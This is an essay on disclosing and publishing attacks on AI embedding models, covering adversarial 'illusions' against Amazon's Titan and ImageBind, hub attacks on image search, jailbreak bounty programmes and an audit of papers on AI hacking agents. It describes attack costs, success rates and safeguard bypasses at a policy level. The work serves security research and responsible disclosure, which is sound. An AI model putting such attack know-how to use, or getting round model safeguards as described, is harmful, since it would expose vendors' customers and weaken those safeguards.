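The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It receives reports of flaws, works out fixes with the affected vendors and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. It is most useful when one flaw affects many products, because no single vendor can then suppress the finding.

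Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, explain that each publicly known software flaw can get a numbered entry, called a CVE, with a severity score and standard names for the affected products. A company can then quickly check whether it runs any of them. Few machine-learning flaws have CVEs. Cattell and colleagues name two, one of which concerned an email filter that gave away enough information for outsiders to copy it. A method for getting past Cylance's malware detector was more like an illusion, since it altered the input to get the wrong answer, but it received only a note from CERT and no CVE.

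### Where the steps strain for an embedding

It is hard to identify a single owner to notify. Illusions exploit the loose arrangement of vectors that contrastive training produces, and many organisations train encoders that way. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used the same pictures to fool both AudioCLIP and Meta's ImageBind, so a report to Meta alone would have left other developers uninformed. Finding the owner is even harder when the encoder is part of another product. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) note in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that many AI applications rely on another company's model, and that researchers may not know which one. They want application vendors either to forward relevant reports or to name the AI services they depend on.

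When the author finds a company to tell, its staff may not agree that there is anything to report. The CVE definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. An encoder that gives an altered photograph the wrong vector is running as its developers built it, and people expect such models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues sensibly distinguish a report that a spam filter missed one email, which is of little use, from a report of an easy method for getting past the filter, which is valuable. A report of illusions is of the second kind, because the attacker can repeat the procedure with any picture and any target.

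The length of the embargo is a bigger problem. Software embargoes commonly last ninety days. Akbarian and colleagues published their defence against illusions 27 months after the attack became public, about nine times as long, and the problem remains open. During a software embargo, the vendor's own engineers write the fix, so keeping the flaw secret from outsiders does little to delay it. Akbarian and colleagues were outsiders who tested their defence on illusions that the attack's discoverers had released, so an embargo would have delayed their start by its full length.

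Even a vendor that wants to fix its encoder may decide that the fix is too expensive or reduces accuracy too much. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a competition to make image classifiers resist small perturbations. The winning entry trained on over a billion extra images, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The brief also reports that OpenAI noticed a bug in the training data of its language model GPT-3 and left it alone because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

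Partial measures are quicker, but they also have drawbacks. Zhang, Suya and colleagues found that common image treatments, such as compression and blurring, reduced the share of searches with the right first result by an average of 14.1%. Hubs built to survive these treatments still came first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind. The researchers count that as a failure of the defence, but a shop owner might find it a worthwhile improvement on the 85% that ordinary hubs achieved against an unprotected system, depending on how many good results the shop loses.

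A vendor that produces a better encoder can install it on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Lohn and Hoffman compare systems that still use such weights to old software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still relied on Windows XP. A small company that copied ImageBind in 2023 and has not updated it since is in a similar position, except that it has no safer version of ImageBind to install.

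That small company is also hard to warn. Amazon has an account for everyone who pays for its embeddings and can write to them all during an embargo. The developers of an open model have no such list, so many of their users will first hear of an attack when the paper comes out. These users cannot use the embargo to prepare, though it may still be worth having if it delays attackers too.

### Proposals for adapting the norm

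Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure of flaws in machine learning should emphasise ways to reduce the damage, because patches may never arrive. They also want researchers to inform users and their security staff as well as vendors. They point out that people who find a software flaw sometimes keep it quiet when no patch is possible, when a patch would not reach most users, or when the software already has known holes. The British government had a policy of not disclosing flaws in software that was "vulnerable-by-design", because it saw no benefit in fixing one hole among many. Applied to embeddings, this reasoning would justify never disclosing a flaw, even though users who can protect themselves without a patch have a reason to know about it.

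Other parts of their brief apply less well to embeddings. They expect many machine-learning flaws to be specific to one user, because systems such as speech recognisers adapt to each person. Amazon presumably serves the same Titan encoder to all its customers, so an illusion could work against many of them, and a single change by Amazon would protect them all. Lohn and Hoffman also consider published attacks unreliable in practice, and see them more as warnings than as threats. The attack on Titan failed more often than it succeeded, but an attacker can easily test each picture in private, so unreliability gives less protection than it would against, say, a pattern painted on a missile launcher.

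Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, *coordinated flaw disclosure*, in which a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The vendor first publishes an extended *model card*, which states what the system should do and which known weaknesses the vendor does not plan to fix soon. If a researcher and the vendor disagree about a report, an independent panel decides, and it can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the researcher. Software automatically checks that the reported behaviour exists, and checks again later in case the flaw returns.

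For embeddings, the model card may be the most useful part. A vendor would have to state either that its encoder resists small perturbations, which would make illusions a reportable flaw, or that it does not, which would warn customers. But the vendor writes the scope and can exclude the whole problem in a sentence. Cattell and colleagues would probably not object much to that exclusion, since they report that many security researchers give adversarial examples low priority at best. They mention that such examples often fail after JPEG compression, which is no longer a safe assumption for illusions, and that real attackers usually have easier options, which still seems true.

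Automatic checking could mislead if the software only reran the researcher's stored perturbed pictures against each new model. Illusions made for one architecture almost never work on another, so a vendor that switched architectures would see the old ones fail and might declare the flaw fixed, even though new illusions could work as well as ever. To test whether the flaw remains, the software would have to repeat the attack on the new encoder.

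*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes a broader set of proposals: standard report forms, programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everybody affected. The shared system matters most here, because an author who finds a weakness common to a dozen encoders should not have to find and persuade a dozen companies separately.

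### What happens when a report arrives

Piao and colleagues studied how AI companies say they will receive reports of security problems. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, in nine categories that ranged from model providers to data-science platforms. Of these, 168 had published a policy or contact, while the other 96 (36%) had no public way to report a security problem. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

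| Profile | Vendors | Treatment of AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | State which AI flaws they accept, or give another address for them | Google, Amazon, Cohere |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no reporting channel (96) or refuse reports about AI (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

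The large sellers of multi-modal embeddings do better than average, but they handle reports differently from one another. Google is one of nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI and explain what they want. Amazon is one of 29 that extend their ordinary security policy to AI flaws but give little further guidance. Cohere is one of eight that direct such reports to a separate channel and pay nothing for them.

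Hardly any policy mentions attacks like illusions. Four put adversarial examples in scope and one put them out of scope. Piao and colleagues report this as an 80% acceptance rate, but it comes from only five policies. Microsoft's policy is one of the more helpful because it describes adversarial perturbations as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", a description that fits illusions well.

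The wording of the report could determine whether the vendor accepts it. Vendors accepted 91% of the AI flaws that their policies defined by a broken security goal, such as one customer reading another's data. They were much less willing to accept harmful output or false answers from a chatbot. Amazon has excluded problems "about responsible AI usage" that have "no clear application security impact", and it might put an email saying that Titan mislabels pictures in that category. The author would do better to explain that an outsider can get a prohibited picture past a customer's filter for a few dollars, and to attach the evidence.

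Published policies are only a rough guide to what companies do. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed some. A company with an excellent policy can also ignore the reports it receives. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies that invisible characters could fool their commercial language models. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. That case is more like illusions than most other cases are, because a person would not notice the altered input and the same attack worked on several companies' models.

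Vendors' policies also tend to lag behind research. Researchers published the first attack for copying a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor in the sample said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. If a vendor's list omits a new kind of attack on embeddings, that is therefore only weak evidence that the vendor would reject a report of it.

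### Non-disclosure agreements

Some companies will listen only to researchers who agree to keep their findings confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this practice for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even problems the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be free to tell that company. Researchers have few good ways to report jailbreaks outside these programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that included instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

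Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for developers. They are also writing about jailbreaks, which differ from attacks on embeddings in two ways. A working jailbreak can give somebody dangerous instructions straight away, which is a good reason to keep the prompts private for a while. And according to the writers, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

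Such an agreement is worse for an embedding because, without a fix, an author who has promised to stay silent until the vendor fixes the problem or consents may have to stay silent indefinitely. It may also prevent the author from warning other companies whose encoders share the weakness. An academic who plans to publish should decline any agreement without a fixed end date and a right to notify others. Declining may mean giving up a reward, but Piao and colleagues found that 16% of vendors accept reports without paying for them, and an unpaid channel is enough for giving notice.

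Anthropic has shown that a company can do without these restrictions. In 2026 it opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that let people use its model Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government and want the same openness for other kinds of jailbreak.

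They would also like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, judge their severity and notify every affected company at once. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities took a first step towards this by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. When many encoders share a weakness, the tool could save the author much of the work of finding their owners. But it is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to respond.

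### Legal protection and legal duties

A researcher who downloads ImageBind and attacks a private copy needs nobody's permission. Testing a commercial service is riskier. The attacks on Amazon's Titan used roughly 20,000 queries per picture on average, all aimed at making the service give wrong answers. Amazon might see that as ordinary paid use or as abuse.

Some vendors reduce the risk with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. A safe harbour may not cover the planned test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, which leaves it unclear whether the safe harbour applies, and the same could happen with illusions. An author who intends to test a commercial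 embedding should therefore check what the policy covers before sending the first query. If the policy is unclear, asking the vendor in writing is safer, though it would be awkward to go ahead after a refusal.

Cattell and colleagues warn that if researchers rely on a company's permission, the company can withhold or withdraw it and threaten to sue to prevent an embarrassing disclosure. They favour legal protection for people who look for flaws in machine learning, similar to the protection that good-faith security researchers already have.

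The law is also beginning to place duties on vendors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure from December 2027. Since September 2026, they have also had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Neither duty falls on the academic who finds a flaw, and a laboratory demonstration would not trigger the 24-hour warning, because nobody has used it against a victim. It is uncertain how far the Act covers an embedding that customers only rent over the internet, since it regulates products rather than services as such.

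### A notification plan for Titan

Zhang, Jha and colleagues do not report notifying Amazon in their preprint. The artifact appendix, a guide to the study's code that USENIX published alongside the proceedings, contains an ethics note that repeats the study's defensive purpose and adds that its data and models are public. It does not mention Amazon. They may still have notified the company, since researchers sometimes contact a vendor without writing about it.

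Amazon has a process for such reports and has used it for another Titan product. *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'* (Wickens and Schulz, 2024) describes a flaw in Amazon's image generator, which marks its pictures with an invisible watermark. Wickens and Schulz, of the security company HiddenLayer, found that they could add the watermark to real photographs and remove it from generated ones. They reported this to Amazon's cloud division, AWS. On 13 September 2024, AWS changed how it applies the watermark. HiddenLayer published its account 34 days later, and AWS thanked the company for its cooperation. AWS was still using the process in 2026, when it credited an outside researcher in a security bulletin for working with it in the same way (AWS, 2026).

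The watermark case shows that AWS will treat a weakness in an AI product as a security matter. But that weakness was easier to fix than an illusion, because AWS could change the watermarking without asking customers to do anything. A new encoder would require customers to recompute their stored vectors.

An author with the Titan results could have told the following parties:

| Whom to tell | What they could do | When |
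|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Repeat the attack, look for suspicious query patterns, warn customers, test the next model | At the start |
| CERT/CC | Reach vendors unknown to the author and prepare a public notice | At the start |
| Developers of OpenCLIP, ImageBind and AudioCLIP | Add a warning to the model's documentation | At the start |
| Other sellers of multi-modal embeddings | Try the attack on their own encoders | During the embargo |
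| Amazon's customers | Stop relying on a single match for important decisions | Through Amazon during the embargo, otherwise on publication |

Amazon could confirm the report quickly, because repeating the hybrid attack on one picture costs only about a dollar in queries. It could then search its records for accounts that submit thousands of slight variations of the same picture. Few honest customers would do that, although a determined attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. When an email filter received a CVE for its flaw, the company behind it responded by returning less information with each answer. Amazon can hardly do the same, because its customers pay for the vector.

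Anyone who receives the details early might leak them, which is a reason to share only what each recipient needs. Other vendors need a description of the method but not its results on a competitor's product, and the developers of open encoders don't need the Titan figures either.

A 90-day embargo would be long enough for everything in the table, since none of it requires new research. The author should name the publication date in the first message and keep to it whether or not Amazon has a fix. One extension of perhaps a month would be reasonable if Amazon had scheduled a specific change, such as a new model or a letter to customers. If Amazon replied that illusions were out of scope, the author would have little reason to wait for Amazon, though the other recipients might still need the time.

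Telling a vendor privately before publication can be worthwhile even when the weakness is an old one. Amazon's engineers surely knew in 2023 that small perturbations can fool image models, and a message saying only that would have helped them little. But they may not have known that an outsider could do it to Titan for a few dollars. That finding is specific to Amazon's product and useful to its customers, and the author can send it in an afternoon.

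The embargo would add little burden, because peer review at a security conference takes months anyway. An author who notifies the vendor on submission gives up only the chance to post the results immediately. In this case, the method was already public when Amazon put Titan's multi-modal embedding on general sale in late November 2023, since the first version of the preprint had appeared in August. An embargo could then have kept secret only that the attack worked on Titan and what it cost. That makes a long embargo harder to justify, but a short one would still have given Amazon time to prepare an answer for its customers.

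### Telling Pinecone about hubs

The hub experiment on Pinecone's image search raises the same question on a smaller scale. The ethics statement by Zhang, Suya and colleagues is one sentence about raising awareness and inspiring defences. It does not mention notifying Pinecone, though again they may still have done so. The team probably had contacts in industry, since the project had funding from Amazon and Google research awards, but a research grant does not provide a way to report flaws.

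Pinecone is an odd recipient for such a report because the weakness was in the CLIP variant behind its example application, not in its database. But Pinecone was well placed to help, since it knows many of the businesses that store vectors, including some that accept uploads from the public. A month would have been enough for it to add a warning to the example and advise those customers to look for items that turn up in too many unrelated searches.

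The author should also have told the developers of the CLIP variant, if the author could identify them. Pinecone would presumably have known who they were, so asking it to pass on the report would have been simplest.

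## Deciding which code, data and details to release

When the embargo ends, the author still has to decide what to publish. A paper can include a working program or give just the success rates, and a company may announce only that a weakness exists. Partnership on AI, which coordinates work on responsible AI across companies and other groups, has issued a white paper with six recommendations on publication for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In its guidance for researchers, it favours publishing as openly as possible in most cases. For riskier work, it treats openness as a spectrum and suggests deciding separately whether to release the findings, data, model and code, and how much of each.

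The main options for publishing an attack on embeddings range from full release to a warning alone. Under the first four options, the paper also explains the method.

| What the author releases | What a defender can still do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full code and models | Repeat the study and adapt the attack to a new defence | A working tool, even for people who could not write one |
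| Perturbed examples, no code | Check the claim and run a first test of a defence | The method and a few pictures of little use |
| Code on request to vetted researchers | The same as with full code, after passing the vetting | The method, and the tool if somebody leaks it |
| Method without code | Rebuild the attack, with some risk of getting it wrong | The method, but with the programming still to do |
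| Results only | Judge the danger and rely less on the embedding | Knowledge of which systems are weak and what an attack costs |
| The bare fact of a weakness | Switch to something safer, if it exists | Knowledge that a search could succeed |

### What working code adds

Zhang, Jha and colleagues released the code and models for illusions, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues did the same for hubs. The encoders and datasets in the illusions study were already public, so the code was the new part. Zhang, Jha and colleagues estimate in their artefact appendix that repeating all ten experiments takes about six and a half hours of a person's time and 126 hours of computing. The code includes the attack that survives JPEG compression, so a defender can start from an attack that has already beaten one defence and adapt it further.

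Attackers save the same labour. The release even has a demonstration in which users can substitute their own picture and text. To see how much protection withholding the code would give, suppose that an attacker first has to write the program at a cost of F and then makes N successful pictures. If c is the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success, each successful picture costs

c/p + F/N

Rebuilding withheld code would cost $2,000 if it took forty hours of programming at $50 an hour. Each successful attack on Titan adds an estimated $2.57, so somebody who wants ten pictures would pay about $203 for each, while a spammer who wants a thousand would pay $4.57 for each. Withholding code therefore deters casual attackers much more than professional ones, and only until somebody rebuilds the program and shares it.

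Zhang, Jha and colleagues left out the code for attacking Titan because running it requires an Amazon account and paid access. The omission probably did little to protect Amazon, since the release includes the query-based attack on two open encoders.

### Perturbed examples and the tool that makes them

Perturbed pictures are much less dangerous than the program that makes them. An attacker wants a particular picture and a particular target, so hardly anyone has a use for a photograph of a dog that ImageBind places near the word "teapot". Anyone can still use that photograph to confirm that the attack works, by encoding it and comparing the vectors. Checking all 50 test pictures on Titan would cost about a third of a cent, though the check would be valid only if Amazon had not changed the model. Readers can verify a success rate only if the release includes the failures as well as the successes.

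Examples allow a first test of a defence, like the one by Akbarian and colleagues, but not an adaptive one.

Repairs to ordinary software can also pass a first test and fail the next. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote exploits and repairs for flawed programs. In 92 of 524 checks in which the original exploit no longer worked, a different exploit did. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent that could read the defender's new code won 115 of 117 rounds. That count overstates the attacker's skill, because the defender also lost if the repair broke the program.

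An author can make a set of examples more useful by including pictures designed to survive common treatments such as JPEG compression. It also makes sense to keep some pictures back, because a detector trained on the published ones could learn to recognise those but few new ones. Heldt and colleagues have a similar worry that if they published their tests' tasks and solutions, future AI models might recall the answers from their training data instead of solving the problems.

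Hubs need more care, because a released hub is a working attack. A hub built for ImageBind could spoil search on any site that uses the model and accepts uploads. It would mainly appeal to vandals, because it would show the researchers' picture rather than the uploader's advertisement. For research on hub detectors, the author could release only the hub's vector. A detector needs nothing else, and nobody can upload a vector to a photo-sharing site. The vector would also be a more realistic test than the ones Cisco's team optimised directly, because it would come from a real altered picture.

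### Code on request

Sharing code only with vetted researchers would still allow adaptive tests. Partnership on AI points out that vetting takes resources, since anyone can claim to be working on a defence, and that refusing people can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. A licence that forbids misuse won't stop someone who intends to break it. Authors also change jobs and stop answering requests. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends a repository such as Zenodo, which can store them permanently while the authors control who gets access.

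Authors could instead offer to attack defences that other people send them, which keeps the program private but takes a lot of their time. A fixed online service could not replace that work, because each defence needs its own attack.

Holding back one part helps only if outsiders cannot work it out from the rest. Partnership on AI describes a scenario in which an organisation misjudges which parts are harmless and a student reconstructs the whole system from them. Reconstructing an illusion attack would be easy because its objective fits on one line. An author who publishes the method should assume that skilled readers will soon write the code themselves.

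### Why researchers reveal less about some weaknesses

Heldt and colleagues released much less than the illusions and hub teams. Their study used five non-public software environments, which included real flaws that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. They withheld the programs, exploit instructions, patches and raw records of the agents' actions. They published anonymised scores and the scripts that analyse them, and offered other researchers controlled access to the rest.

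As a result, outsiders can recompute the tables but cannot judge the scoring. The average repair score was zero in two of the five environments, and outsiders cannot tell whether those flaws were hard to repair or the tests were too strict. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions limit how far others can repeat the work.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed even less in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

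Four months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open about other attacks on cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The company published full papers on both, demonstration code for the HAWK attack, and the model's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea for the AES attack. It had given HAWK's designers the attack in June, about a month before publication.

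| Case | Could attackers use the details? | Why would defenders need them? | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusions and hubs | Yes | To build and test defences | Method, code and models |
| Heldt and colleagues | Yes, against unpatched programs | To repair the programs, whose developers already had a private report | Scores and analysis scripts |
| HAWK and weakened AES | No, since no deployed system is affected | To judge the designs | Full papers and some code |
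| December 2026 cryptography | Probably | To decide what to replace first | The bare fact |

In July, publishing the details carried almost no risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. In December, the main remedy already existed. A bank can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak, although knowing would help it decide which systems to move first. Secrecy gives the bank more time to finish the move. Heldt and colleagues can keep details secret until the disclosure process is complete, then release more.

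Embeddings differ from all of these cases because defenders have no safer standard to move to and no vendor is preparing a patch. Outside researchers would have to invent the remedy, and they need the attack method to do it. A shop would learn almost nothing about what to change from a bare announcement that "some commercial embeddings" have a weakness. A specialist could guess the details, whereas the cryptographic weaknesses had not come to light publicly despite years of expert study.

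Saying very little also causes problems in cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Outsiders also cannot check the December warning, and Partnership on AI warns that a company may use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. There is some evidence that the warning is sincere. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the US government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December.

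Withholding code does less harm when people can check the result another way. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running it on a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up is much harder to verify. The model found the AES attack in a week, but Anthropic's two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Illusions are easy to check even without the code. Someone independent could choose some pictures and target sentences, ask the author for the altered pictures, and encode them to check the result.

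### Open-science rules at security conferences

Security conferences have been pushing authors towards full release. NDSS, one of the main ones, argues that published artefacts help other researchers build on a study and compare their work with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply a similar standard in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of attacks and defences that use image-generating models. One of the eight questions they use to assess a paper's quality is whether it releases code or another reproducible artefact.

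Partnership on AI foresaw a conflict in which a team withholds data for safety and a conference then rejects the paper for not sharing it. The current rules leave more room than that:

| Conference | Is sharing compulsory? | Treatment of dangerous artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, with justified exceptions | Reviewers must accept the reason, or the authors must share or face rejection |
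| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, for whatever can be public | "Adversarial risk" is an accepted reason to withhold |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, where legal, ethical and practical | Authors must justify each omission |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | No, but strongly encouraged | Evaluators accept delayed release, but not permanent secrecy |

Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX Security can withdraw an accepted paper if its authors fail to share their artefacts. Authors who withhold one dangerous file must still share the rest, and USENIX will withdraw a paper whose authors restrict harmless artefacts. ACM CCS lists responsible disclosure among the valid reasons for omitting an artefact. Authors who never intend to release an attack program can still publish at IEEE S&P, but they cannot have the program evaluated or earn a badge for it.

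In its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), USENIX asks authors to show reviewers their artefacts if at all possible, even those that will stay private. This is a sensible compromise, because reviewers can check the result without the public getting the tool. But it depends on the conference keeping submissions secret. On 16 January 2026, an attacker broke into HotCRP, a website that manages conference submissions, and downloaded documents, including attachments, from about 500 papers sent to ACM CCS, according to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026). For an especially dangerous tool, the author could ask the programme chairs whether a supervised demonstration would do instead.

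Zhang, Suya and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle to justify testing hubs with full access to the encoder. Under this rule from cryptography, a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The principle gives vendors a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it does not oblige authors to publish every attack tool.

Researchers who withhold work can also lose credit for a discovery. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic *hash* of the paper, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but when the paper comes out, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published.

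### A worked choice for a commercial embedding

Suppose a team develops a new query-only attack on a widely used commercial embedding. The attack gives 60% of pictures the label the attacker chose, at about a dollar per success, and it still works after JPEG compression. The team also has a white-box version for ImageBind. The vendor has had 90 days' notice and has no fix. Some customers use the embedding to screen uploads, but always with a second check.

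The team should publish the results, including the failures, and explain the method. Customers need the success rate to decide how much to trust the embedding, and researchers need the method to look for a defence. The team should also release the white-box code and a set of perturbed examples for ImageBind. Defenders who work on their own encoders can then run adaptive tests, and attackers gain little because similar code is already public.

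The query-only program should stay out of the public release because it makes attacks on the commercial service cheap. The vendor and the reviewers should get it, and other researchers should be able to request it. Defenders who need a test that doesn't use gradients can start with the older query-based code from the illusions study.

Before settling on this plan, the team could check whether withholding the program would achieve anything. It could give the draft paper to an AI coding agent running on the team's own computers and time the agent as it rebuilds the attack. If the agent succeeds in an afternoon, F is close to zero and the restriction mostly inconveniences honest researchers, so the team might as well release everything. If the agent fails after several days, restricting the program for a year is probably worthwhile. The team should announce a date for reconsidering the decision,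 a practice that Partnership on AI calls periodic evaluation.

Other events could change the plan sooner. If the vendor installs an encoder that withstands the attack, the team should release the program so that outsiders can test the new model. If another group publishes equivalent code, withholding the program would no longer protect anyone. Evidence that criminals already use the attack would be a reason to give the program to more defenders quickly, since those criminals would not need the team's copy.

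Higher stakes would justify holding back more. If some customers used the embedding as their only filter against images of child abuse, the team should at first publish only the results and give those customers a fixed period to add a second check. The team could publish the method when that period ends. If a competitor already sold an embedding that resisted the attack, customers could switch to it without knowing the method, so the team could reasonably keep the method private for longer.

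## Writing and reviewing the ethics statement

Authors have to explain to reviewers their decisions about whom to warn and what to release, usually in a short ethics statement at the end of the paper. Until recently, few authors wrote about ethics at all. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, searched the papers of the four leading security conferences for vocabulary to do with ethics and found it in only 22% of those from 2024. At USENIX Security, where the illusions paper appeared that year, the share was 28%. Zhang, Jha and colleagues did more than most of their peers by including a one-sentence ethics section, though a section that short would probably have got the paper rejected two years later.

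### What the conferences require

USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Many authors were unprepared for the rule, and Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because of missing sections.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX asked for an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Unless authors could justify another approach, they had to answer four questions:

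- Whom might the research affect, including companies, the public and the research team?
- What harm might the experiments and the publication do to each of them, judged by stated principles such as those of the Menlo Report?
- What did the authors do to reduce these harms, and which harms remain?
- Why did they decide to do the research, and why did they decide to publish it?

The last question covers both the decision to run an experiment and the decision to publish it, because publishing a harmless experiment can still cause harm. USENIX reminds authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished work.

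The other conferences ask for less. The table combines the USENIX and IEEE calls for papers with comparisons from Hantke and colleagues and from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026).

| Conference | Ethics section | Harms and benefits | Telling the vendor | Who examines problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory | Full analysis for each affected party | Before submission, unless the authors justify a delay | Ethics committee |
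| IEEE S&P 2026 | Compulsory, but may read "None" | Where relevant | By the rebuttal deadline | Ethics committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Only if the work raises ethical questions | As for USENIX, if so | As for USENIX, if so | Chairs of each subject track |
| NDSS 2026 | Only if the work raises ethical questions | Authors must address harm from both the research and its publication | Expected if they find a vulnerability | Ethics committee |

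For an attack on a commercial embedding, the rule on telling the vendor matters most. IEEE S&P strongly recommends notifying vendors before submission but lets authors wait until they respond to reviewers. In the two rounds for 2026, that was 81 and 96 days after the submission deadline, so a team could submit the Titan attack and leave Amazon uninformed for about three more months. USENIX expects notice as soon as researchers discover a vulnerability. At both conferences, authors can report privately to a vendor without breaching anonymous review, so they don't need to delay notice to stay anonymous.

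USENIX has since relaxed its rules. For the 2027 conference, whose second submission deadline is 26 January 2027, an ethics appendix is only "strongly encouraged". USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers can still ask for more information, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. If a new attack on a commercial service has no fix, it surely poses a substantial risk, so its authors would be wise to answer the 2026 questions anyway.

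The main machine-learning conferences, where many attacks on embeddings also appear, have generally asked for less detail than USENIX. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. ICLR's ethics statement is optional. None of these formats requires authors to analyse the effects on each affected party, as the USENIX format does.

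### An audit of papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito examined how well authors had met such requirements in a neighbouring field. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. A database search returned 215 papers, of which 35 qualified. The other 19, including preprints the database had missed, came from 186 relevant papers that cited either of two early studies.

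They scored each paper on eleven points. Seven concern what the authors discuss or document:

- whether there is an ethics section
- who is affected and who benefits
- whether the authors weigh good against bad consequences
- whether they recognise dual use
- whether they consider what stronger future models would change
- how they kept the experiment itself safe
- whether an ethics board reviewed the work

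The other four points cover how authors deal with outsiders: reporting new vulnerabilities, reporting ways around an AI model's safeguards, limiting what authors release, and advising defenders. For most points, a paper could score as explicit, partial or absent. Four points, such as reporting new vulnerabilities, could also count as not applicable. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

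| What the authors report | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Some protection for the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| Recognition of dual use | 57% |
| Two or more affected parties, with benefits | 56% |
| Both good and bad consequences | 44% |
| A separate ethics section | 37% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a stated decision | 7% |

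Eight papers had a concrete countermeasure, defined as a report to a vendor or model provider, a stated restriction on access for security reasons, or advice specific to AI attackers. Only seven of the 31 papers whose authors recognised dual use had one, so even authors who saw the danger usually reported nothing specific to reduce it. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider.

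The audit measures what papers report, which may differ from what researchers did. Twenty-three papers did not mention whether their code was available, and some researchers may have kept it private for safety. Happe and Cito therefore also tried very generous assumptions. When they counted all unmentioned code as deliberately withheld and accepted general advice as a countermeasure, the number of papers with a countermeasure rose to 38. They also counted laboratory precautions as recognition of dual use, which raised the number of papers recognising it to 52, still more than the number with a countermeasure.

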